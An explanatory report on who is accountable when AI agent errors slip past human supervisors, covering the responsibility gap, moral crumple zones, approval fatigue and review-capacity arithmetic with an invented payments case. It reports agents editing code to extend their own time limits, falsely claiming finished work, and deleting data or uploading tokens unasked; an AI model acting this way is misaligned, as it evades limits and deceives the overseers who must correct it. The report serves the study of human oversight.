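# Accountability for AI agent errors that human supervisors miss

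## Background: agents, supervisors and the meaning of accountability

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions through tools such as files, code, payments or messages. Organisations that use agents often appoint a human supervisor to check, approve, correct or stop what the agent does. When an agent's error gets through human review (a missed error), people may disagree about who has to explain it, who deserves blame and who pays. The disagreement is hardest to settle when the supervisor had the title and the power to approve the agent's actions, but too little time, information or authority to catch the error.

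Two organisations matter besides the supervisor. The provider builds or supplies the AI system, and the deployer uses it in its own work and appoints the supervisor. A company that builds an agent for its own accounts department is both provider and deployer.

### What an agent does, and where a person can check it

A conventional prediction system takes an input and returns an output, such as a score for how likely an invoice is to be fraudulent. Somebody then decides what to do about the score. An agent goes on to act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and starts again. A mistake in one step can therefore become the starting point of the next, and some steps, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, take effect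 before anyone has looked at them.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) describe the difference as one of delegation. A driver who relies on an airbag delegates an action, while someone who gives an agent a goal also delegates discretion, the judgement about how to reach it. In a typical agent, a large language model interprets the goal and breaks it into a plan, and an "action layer" of connected tools and services carries the plan out. Either step can go wrong. Passi and Singh cite The AI Scientist, a research system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments exceeded the time limit its testers had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit rather than make the experiments faster, which is what the testers wanted.

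An agent's discretion also means that a correct result is weak evidence that the agent did the work correctly. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed averages for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

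A review is a check that a person makes on an agent before, during or after it acts. Passi and Singh call the first kind steering: someone sets the agent's permissions and budget, revises its plan, or decides which actions will need approval. Monitoring happens while the agent runs, often at points where it pauses for human approval. Auditing is examining the outputs and the record of activity afterwards. An audit can cover everything the agent did, but it may come too late to undo any of it, and it can require a lot of reading. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, exchanged 90 messages and produced a 7,230-word log to answer a single trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

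How often a person can intervene depends on how much autonomy the deployer allows the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, describes autonomy as a spectrum of user roles, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Much of the argument about missed errors concerns approvers. An approver does little of the work and may see little of it, but makes the last decision before the action takes effect.

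### An example: 600 payments a day

The following case is invented, and it will serve throughout.

A company uses an agent to prepare payments to its suppliers. The agent reads invoices and correspondence, keeps the suppliers' bank details up to date, and proposes 600 payments a day, of which 12 (2%) are wrong. One supervisor decides whether to approve each payment. She has 420 working minutes a day, which is less than a minute per payment. She can't see the emails behind changes to bank details, and she can reject a payment but can't pause the agent.

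One day she approves a fraudulent payment of $48,000.

In the terms above, the company is the deployer, and the software firm that sold it the agent is the provider. The payment is a missed error because it went through a review that did not stop it.

### Four things people call responsibility

"She was responsible for that payment" could mean at least four things, and people arguing about cases like this one often shift from one meaning to another.

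"Responsibility" may describe a task. The company told the supervisor to approve payments, so approving them is her responsibility, just as locking up at night is the caretaker's. This was true before the fraud, and calling it her responsibility does not imply that she did it well or badly.

It may describe a causal contribution. Had she rejected the payment, the money would have stayed in the account. But other people's conduct also contributed to the loss. A fraudster set out to steal the money, somebody at the company decided that one person could approve 600 payments, and somebody at the company or the provider decided what the approval screen would show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people generally act within systems where humans and technology share tasks and affect each other, which makes it hard to trace harm directly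 to one person's act. People can also contribute to an outcome without deserving blame for it, as the bank's staff did when they helped to move the money.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The article is about the institutions of the European Union, but its terms fit other organisations well enough. The definition is useful mostly because it separates accountability from transparency and control. A company that publishes its AI agent's logs is transparent, but it is not accountable unless a particular body examines them and can demand answers. A manager who can switch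 the agent off has control over it, which is also different from accountability. Bovens requires every element of the definition, though the consequences need only be possible. He chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" partly because many ombudsmen get people redress without any formal power to punish.

The supervisor may well have to answer to more than one forum, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Her manager might ask whether she kept up with the queue, while an auditor asks whether she verified the bank details, and conduct that satisfies one could displease the other. The forum, in turn, faces the problem of many hands, where so many people shaped the outcome that an outsider can hardly tell who contributed what. Bovens lists four ways to deal with this. The forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member it likes, or each individual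 in proportion to what they did. Bovens considers the last morally far more adequate than blaming people by rank or membership. It is also the most demanding, because the forum has to find out what each person did, whereas it can largely avoid that work by calling the organisation to account.

Liability, finally, is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm. Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, divides it into three kinds in an interview excerpt in Stanford CIS's *When your driverless car crashes, who will be responsible?* Criminal liability can end in a conviction, quasi-criminal liability covers minor offences such as speeding, and civil liability settles who must compensate the victim. Smith adds that one party's liability rarely excludes another's. A court might in principle find against both the deployer and the provider.

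These meanings can apply to different parties. The supervisor might have to explain herself to her manager, and lose her job over it, while the company bears the whole $48,000. Or the company might owe a supplier money even though no one there did anything wrong. So saying who was responsible is of little use unless the speaker makes clear which of the four meanings they intend.

### The responsibility gap

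Much of the philosophical debate goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the principle that people can justly be held responsible only for what they control. Matthias takes control to require that a person knows the relevant facts, can decide freely, and can choose among suitable alternatives.

For ordinary machines, the principle gives clear answers. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave and, through the operating manual, in effect transfers control to the operator, who can then predict what the machine will do. If a man burns his house down while using a candle properly, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not ordinarily explode. Sometimes neither the manufacturer nor the operator has control. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm,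 with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss.

Learning machines disrupt this arrangement because they change their own rules while operating. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's operator could have predicted this. Matthias argues that such cases are multiplying, and that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility for them conflict with our sense of justice because nobody has enough control over the machine's actions. He calls this the responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but nobody meets the usual conditions for being responsible for it. Society could close the gap by giving up such machines, but he does not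 think that is realistic.

Checking a proposed payment takes less time than preparing one, so a company can save money by using an agent and a human checker together, as the invented company does. In a footnote, Matthias too quickly rejects the suggestion that a human expert should simply check the machine's work and take responsibility for it. He is discussing a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, and he argues that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. He does identify the pressure on the arrangement, though, because the agent saves less the more thoroughly the supervisor checks.

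Matthias's account of the responsibility gap needs adjusting to fit present-day agents, because many of them run on a language model that does not change while in use. Their behaviour is hard to predict mainly because they make and revise plans in situations that nobody specified beforehand. Philosophers still dispute whether the gap is real and whether anything can fill it.

### The moral crumple zone

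Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, was interested in cases where blame falls on the wrong person, or at least on too few people.

The idea grew out of work on aviation. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, reviewed the history of autopilots and cruise control and found that the focus on human responsibility persisted even as automation took over more human tasks. The phrase "moral crumple zone" had appeared in print by about the same time, in Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes, you could still be the one who gets sued*, apparently from the summer of 2015. Elish presented a paper on it at the University of Miami in April 2016, posted a preprint that month, and published the journal article three years later.

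*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame despite having had only limited control over the system. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

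Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They wrongly believed there was too much water in the system and shut off the remaining auxiliary pumps, which made matters worse. The plant's management had also ignored earlier trouble with filters in the feedwater pipes. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed, but objects that a story about operators leaves out the people who designed the control room, ran the plant and regulated it.

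Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the automation returned control to the pilots. The pilots, two of whom had flown mostly in highly automated aircraft, failed to recover from a stall. Much of the American press coverage centred on their mistakes. Elish also points to a US regulation, unchanged for decades, that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software now does most of the flying.

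Not every such accident produces a crumple zone. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and blame went to the software and the manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned fault, and that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain. Her evidence is a few famous accidents and their press coverage, which is enough to show that the pattern occurs but not how common it is. She examines public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, though she expects that these perceptions may carry over into the law.

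The two ideas can apply to the same event. Elish suggests that operators absorb responsibility precisely when it would otherwise fall to no one. Passi and Singh extend the worry to AI agents, whose users may remain formally accountable while losing track of how the agent reached its decisions.

The payments supervisor could be an example of either. By Matthias's test she had partial control at best, because she didn't have the email behind the new bank details and had little time to decide. But she could have rejected the payment, and unlike the Therac-25 technicians, she made a decision about the very thing that went wrong. The company chose the number of payments and the number of supervisors, and the provider sold an agent that proposed a payment to a fraudster. Someone will have to bear the $48,000 loss and someone will probably have to explain it, but these facts don't settle who should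 do either.

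## How an agent's error gets past a supervisor

The payments supervisor's review could have failed in several ways when she let a fraudulent payment through. To stop an agent's error, a supervisor needs to have it in front of her, find it among everything else on the screen, recognise it as an error, do so before it causes harm, and be able to stop it. Knowing only that she clicked "approve" isn't enough to tell which of these went wrong.

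Most of the recent measurements come from software development, where many programmers now hand work to coding agents. A programmer usually gave the agent its task, can read what it produced and can switch it off. The payments supervisor has less information and less control, so some of the failures below may be more common in jobs like hers than among programmers, though that is an inference.

### The supervisor never sees the error

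Sometimes the agent acts without asking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files, but users could turn off many of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks. A human sees an error in one of those sessions only after the agent has acted, if at all.

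An agent can also do harm that leaves no trace in the work it hands over. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and that an agent can expose a secret merely by reading a file, without any sign in the finished code. In their survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 63% compared the agent's code with the requirements, but only 20% logged or audited its actions.

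In other cases the agent leaves a record, but the record is false. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to work with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Such false reports seem to be common, since 41% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

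Supervisors may also check an agent's plan instead of its work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Many of the developers relied heavily on the agent's plan when reviewing its work, assuming that the agent had followed it. A supervisor who reads only the plan will miss any departure from it.

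The payments case is an example of this if the only sign of fraud was in the email asking for new bank details. The supervisor would then have had to infer the fact she most needed, like the operators at Three Mile Island.

### The error gets buried

Showing a supervisor everything creates a different problem. Passi and Singh note that Magentic-One's log for a single trivia question was about as long as a research paper. They add that an agent's records are scattered across plans, tool calls and memory, and that even users who have all of them often can't work out why the agent chose a particular tool or relaxed a constraint.

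The Magentic-UI study had participants run three tasks at once to encourage multitasking. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, a list of tuna appetisers wrong in five of ten, and a calculation of the savings from annual aquarium passes wrong in ten of twelve. In most of the faulty appetiser lists, the agent had failed to scroll to the recipe site's appetiser section, although its heading was visible on the screen. Participants found the agent's commentary long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing the moment something happened. These counts measure the joint result, so they don't show how many other errors the participants caught along the way.

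Shortening the record of an agent's work may not help supervisors catch more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary on another 12 people, who had to decide whether the agent's answer to a question was correct. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 more people. These participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 of a standard deviation, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. With so few participants, the study could easily have failed to detect a modest gain in accuracy. When participants missed an error, the new interface also made them more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 of a standard deviation, which could make missed errors harder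 to correct.

Sometimes there is too much work for a supervisor to read. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents generate, and 55% found it difficult to review large changes or changes across several files. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites one programmer in another study who reported that their weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Nobody reads that much code in a week as carefully as they would read a few hundred lines.

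### The supervisor sees the error but does not recognise it

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded where 36 people looked, what they clicked and how their bodies responded as they completed programming tasks with a coding agent. On some tasks the agent produced correct code. On others its code contained either a defect that made the automatic checks fail or a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily identified faulty code when the failure was visible, but they often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks, and others never produced any evidence that could have exposed the defect. In a few cases, participants had evidence of the defect but misread it.

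A supervisor may also need knowledge that isn't on the screen to recognize an error. The researchers whom Passi and Singh observed were testing whether agents could classify a fruit fly's leg movements from video. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that passes data between the two programming languages can shift every label by one frame. The code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment. In the case where a single fly stood in for the whole group, the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

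#### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, even when the person has evidence that it is wrong. In the studies of Magentic-UI, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and displays that emphasised the overall process made this worse.

Seeing the agent's decision first may make a supervisor more likely to miss an error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on anchoring, which found that people are more likely to agree with an AI system when they see its decision before forming their own. An approval prompt always shows the agent's decision first, so the payments supervisor has no chance to consider which account a supplier uses before the agent proposes one.

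#### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval requests, most of them harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 article puts the figure at 97%.

These approval rates alone are weak evidence of how closely supervisors pay attention. Of the 600 payments the invented company's agent proposes each day, 588 are correct, so a perfect supervisor would approve 98% of them, close to the 100% rate of one who approved everything without looking. A rate of 97% could come from careful supervisors with a reliable agent or from careless supervisors with any agent, and the only way to distinguish the two is to run a test with known errors.

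Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know which behaviour mattered. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

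The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. But about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on, when they had little reason to be tired, so fatigue can't be the main reason people missed it. There are also reasons to be cautious about the numbers. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. Anthropic was comparing them with an automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the result supported its plan to make the checker the default. A developer protecting her own company's data might well do better than 13.6%, though the study doesn't show how much better.

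The problem may not be confined to paid testers. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had taken a seriously harmful action, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly asked for. An AI model graded the sessions, and because all of them had been flagged, 6.3% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

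Care in one kind of review doesn't seem to carry over to another. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Awareness of danger didn't help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are developers' own estimates of their habits, though people don't usually exaggerate how careless they are, and the sample was not random.

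#### Loss of vigilance when errors are rare

Long stretches without an error may make a supervisor less watchful even if she isn't tired. Passi and Singh argue that this can make a highly reliable agent harder to supervise than an unreliable one. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before the programming experiment. One described examining the system's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job. That can be a sensible use of time when mistakes do little harm, but a supervisor who sees a run of good results learns about common errors and very little about rare ones. For example, a month of correct payments to existing suppliers is poor evidence about what the agent will do with a forged email.

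In the existing agent data, the effect of the rarity of dangerous commands is hard to separate from that of fatigue. A tester in Anthropic's study who has answered 50 harmless prompts has clicked more than one who has answered five, and also has more reason to expect the next prompt to be harmless. Either fatigue or this expectation could explain the decline. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to vary how often dangerous commands appear while keeping the number of prompts the same.

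### The supervisor recognises the error too late

Noticing an error is of limited use after the agent has taken an irreversible step. In one incident in Anthropic's internal log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. An engineer who reads the record the next morning may understand exactly what happened, but too late to prevent it. Even reversible mistakes become harder to undo as later steps build on them.

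Catching an error in time generally means watching the agent while it works, and the evidence on whether people do this is mixed. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, most of whom never actively looked at an agent's reasoning as it ran. Those who did mostly skimmed it. They tended to notice trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. But in a survey a year later, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The interviewees had mostly given their agents small, quick tasks, so waiting for the result may have been reasonable. It's also easier to agree on a questionnaire that you watch the agent than to tell an interviewer what you watched for.

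The deployer and provider decide in advance much of when a supervisor can step in. An approval step before a payment can prevent a loss, while the same step an hour later can only record it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines 63 public documents about agents for such controls, including 46 research papers and 17 other sources such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. Of these, 37 clearly described records of what the agent did, but only six made clear where in the process someone or something could stop the agent, and only two made clear how to recover from a wrong action. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, and they caution that a system may have controls that its public documents don't mention. Still, the imbalance suggests that designers find it easier to describe how they record an agent's actions than how anyone can interrupt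 them.

### The supervisor recognises the error but cannot stop it

A supervisor may spot an error in time and still lack the technical means to correct it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that correcting an agent in the middle of a run did not get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Others said they had to review all the code again after every correction, since the agent might have changed something else. When each correction takes so much work, a busy supervisor has a reason to let a doubtful result stand.

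The obstacle can also be organisational. The same developer used an agent that another team had set up, and didn't think their own team could choose the underlying model. If the payments supervisor notices that the agent has accepted forged bank details for one supplier, she can't pause it while someone checks the other suppliers' details. She can only keep rejecting payments one at a time as the queue grows.

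Researchers have less evidence on this failure than on the others, probably because they have mostly studied people who can close the program whenever they like. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites one relevant comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them. If that result holds more widely, better-designed approval points would mainly reduce the number of errors that reach a supervisor, and would do less to help her correct the ones that do.

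### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the abilities of the people who supervise it. A machine takes over the routine work, and the human operator stays on to deal with the cases it can't handle. But operators kept up their skills and their sense of what the system was doing through the routine work. Without that practice, they are less prepared to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared to intervene as the machine takes on more of the work.

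Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a feedback loop, which they present as a risk rather than something they have observed. Developers commonly train AI systems on human judgements, and a tired supervisor approves confident, easily skimmed summaries. If developers count those approvals as successes, training could favour agents that produce more such summaries, which would make supervisors less attentive.

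Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from earlier automation, such as studies of how operators lose track of a system they only monitor, and from research on AI that gives advice or generates text. One study they cite measured reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. But writing an essay with a chatbot differs from checking an agent's payments, and a difference in brain activity during a task doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill. On agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on published self-reports by programmers and on the 17 interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Passi is an author of both papers, and 12 of the 17 interviewees worked for one company, so the later paper adds little independent confirmation. The interviews do support a narrower point, since developers described feeling so distant from code they hadn't written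 that one struggled to change a font size.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete an initial task but reduced their understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the program without the agent. This is good evidence that people understand a piece of work less well when they delegate it, but not that they become worse programmers. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on a system for adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, reports a survey of 21 experienced users in which 12 named the erosion of their own understanding of the code as a leading concern and 13 named subtle bugs that pass review.

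Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for authority to act, often in the middle of a complicated plan. This is a good reason to think that supervising an agent is harder than judging search results, but it doesn't show that people fail to improve with practice. There are hints that they at least change their methods. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users let the agent proceed automatically more often but also interrupted it more often. These users may be learning where to look, or they may just be running into more trouble because they approve so much.

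The claim therefore looks strongest for attention within a session and for knowledge of the particular work an agent has done. For general skill, Bainbridge's mechanism is plausible, but to test it, researchers would need to follow the same supervisors for months and measure whether they catch fewer errors than at the start. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on the decline in different workplaces.

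### When human review catches errors

Human review can still catch agent errors. The participants who overlooked silent defects could find faults when a check failed, which suggests that many of them lacked a reason to look closely rather than the ability to understand what they saw. Anthropic's engineers also refuse some dangerous actions in real work. To test its automatic checker, the company collected 52 cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, drawn from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later. The checker missed 17% of them, so Anthropic warned that the checker was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

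People catch errors more easily when they have something definite to check. The researcher in the fruit-fly laboratory plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs over time. The two lines should rise and fall alternately when a fly walks, so if they didn't, he could see at a glance that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He didn't need to read the agent's log, though he did need to know how flies walk. Programmers can similarly check a "diff", which shows exactly which lines have changed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of risky action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files, without close review. But cautious people may do both, so the survey can't establish that inspecting diffs made anyone more careful.

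Experienced developers also limit what they have to supervise. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 developers, all with at least three years' professional experience. These developers planned the work, supervised the agents actively and gave them only a few tasks at a time, although they didn't always read the resulting code. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues read and approved every line when the code was part of a larger system, because coworkers would expect that developer to know exactly how it worked. Neither study measured how many errors these habits caught. The payments supervisor can't adopt most of these habits because she doesn't choose the size of the task or the number of payments.

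Whether a supervisor catches an error may depend as much on what she has to approve as on how carefully she works. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the agent's plans. Some of those rejections must reflect changes of mind or taste rather than errors caught. But a plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms users can compare with what they wanted, which a single command often doesn't.

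## What a supervisor needs: time, information and authority

The payments supervisor has 42 seconds for each payment, no access to the emails behind a change of bank details, and a button that rejects one payment at a time. Time, information and authority are her oversight resources. Passi and Singh advise deployers to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to make intervention meaningful. A company following this advice has to work out how much of each is enough, and time is the easiest to measure.

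### How much time a review needs

Suppose the supervisor needs four minutes to check a payment properly, which means opening the invoice, comparing it with the order and confirming that the account belongs to the supplier. Checking all 600 payments would take 2,400 minutes a day, but she has only 420 available.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output in fields where errors are costly, measures this kind of shortage with a coverage ratio, C/(VL). C is the reviewer time available, V is the number of outputs that need review, and L is the time one proper review takes. The company's ratio is 420/(600 × 4), or 0.175. When the ratio is below one, reviewers must skip some outputs or check each one less thoroughly.

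Which of these does less damage depends on how quickly the chance of spotting an error rises with time. For illustration, let that chance be d(t) = 1 − e^(−t/2), where t is in minutes. The supervisor would then spot 30% of errors in 42 seconds, 63% in two minutes and 86% in four, with each minute adding less than the one before.

At 42 seconds per payment, she would miss about 8.5 of the day's 12 errors. Six supervisors could spend four minutes on every payment and would miss about 1.6. The company could also keep one supervisor and have her check only the 105 payments that look riskiest, for four minutes each. If those payments contain nine of the errors, she would overlook about 1.2 of them and never see the other three, for a total of about 4.2 missed.

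| Arrangement | Time per reviewed payment | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, all 600 payments | 42 seconds | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Six supervisors, all 600 payments | 4 minutes | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| One supervisor, the 105 riskiest | 4 minutes | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| One supervisor, 105 at random | 4 minutes | 1.8 | 10.2 |

Picking 105 payments at random is worse than glancing at all 600, because the other 495 miss out on the valuable first seconds of review. Selective review beats the glance only if the chosen payments contain at least 4.1 of the errors, about twice as many as chance would put there. So the company needs a fairly good idea of which payments are risky before it tells the supervisor to ignore the others.

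*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends focusing on fewer cases when the number of reviewers is fixed, but warns that false alarms can overwhelm a review queue when most actions are harmless. In the example, the filter wrongly flags 96 of the 588 correct payments, or 16%. If it flagged 30% of the correct payments and found the same nine errors, the supervisor would have to check about 185 payments, with 2.3 minutes for each, and would miss 5.9 errors instead of 4.2.

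Five extra supervisors would stop about 6.8 more errors a day than one supervisor working alone at speed. If each costs the company $300 a day, they pay for themselves once the average missed error costs more than about $220. That is likely if even a few errors resemble the $48,000 fraud, and less likely if nearly all are duplicate payments that suppliers will return. (Whether the law obliges the company to spend the money is a separate matter.)

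A better agent can also partly make up for a smaller staff. If the provider halved the agent's error rate, the 42-second review would miss 4.2 errors, the same number that the selective review misses now. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, compared a stronger model working alone with a weaker model whose drafts were reviewed by another model. No errors got through either way, but the version with review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. The test used only 20 sets of documents and did not include human reviewers.

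### What the calculation assumes, and how to test it

The calculation treats all errors as equally costly and equally hard to spot. It leaves no time for the supervisor to act on the errors she finds, such as by phoning a supplier. It also treats her as being as alert at the 600th payment as at the first, which probably makes the arrangement with the most payments look better than it is. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two automatic filters, one of which refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and the other 500. A reviewer who sees a dangerous action near the end of the longer list has already approved hundreds of harmless ones.

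The most important factor is how error detection improves with the time spent on each payment. If a supervisor needs a full minute just to open the invoice and find the order, she might catch almost no errors at 42 seconds per payment, and reviewing all 600 would waste her day.

Some evidence from human work suggests that less time means worse review. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application as they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. This supports a curve in which review quality rises with time, but examiners spend hours on each application, so the research can't show what happens between 42 seconds and four minutes.

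*Counting the Bandages* measured how the share of defects an AI reviewer caught changed with the number of facts it could look up. The experiment planted defects in AI-written drafts and varied the limit on lookups. With no lookups the reviewer caught none of the defects, with one it caught 32%, with three 48%, and with nine all of them. The paper states explicitly that this is not evidence about people, though the same method would work on them.

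The company could add payments it knows are wrong to the supervisor's queue and have the bank block them so that no money leaves if she approves them. It would set different time limits and record the share she catches under each. It should set the limits itself instead of recording how long she chooses to take, because people spend longer on payments that already look suspicious. About 80 test payments per time limit would measure a detection rate of 30% to within ten percentage points. At four a day, each limit would take 20 working days to test, and four a day is few enough that her expectations wouldn't change much.

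Auditing a random sample of approved payments would take longer. If supervisors spend 42 seconds on each payment, about 1.4% of the payments they approve would be wrong, so an auditor would need to recheck around 700 to find ten missed errors. At four minutes each, that would take 47 hours. But an audit finds the agent's real errors, including kinds that the company might not think to invent for a test of its supervisors.

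Without either kind of check, the company could easily fail to notice that its supervisor is short of time. Suppose the agent's workload doubles to 1,200 payments, with 24 errors. At 21 seconds per payment, the supervisor catches 3.9 errors instead of 3.5, so her record looks slightly better, but she misses 20 instead of 8.5. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that institutions respond to the errors they observe, and the number observed here hardly changes.

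### How many agents one person can run

The payments arrive as separate items, but other supervisors look after several agents that each work alone for a while and then need attention. Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can run this way, a number that Olsen and Goodrich call fan-out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*.

It depends on two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back up. Then:

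FO = NT/IT + 1

If a coding agent can work for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, one person can run five of them (12/3 + 1). While she deals with one, the other four keep working.

Five is the best case, because it requires the agents to need help one after another without overlapping. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a machine spends waiting (WT):

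FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each agent waits three minutes on average, the same person can run 12/6 + 1 = 3 agents. An agent may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell simulated a mission against air defences in which one person supervised four unmanned aircraft. When they included the waits, the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by up to 67%, and failure to notice was the largest cause. The predicted number fell by 36% even for a highly automated system that called on the operator only for exceptions.

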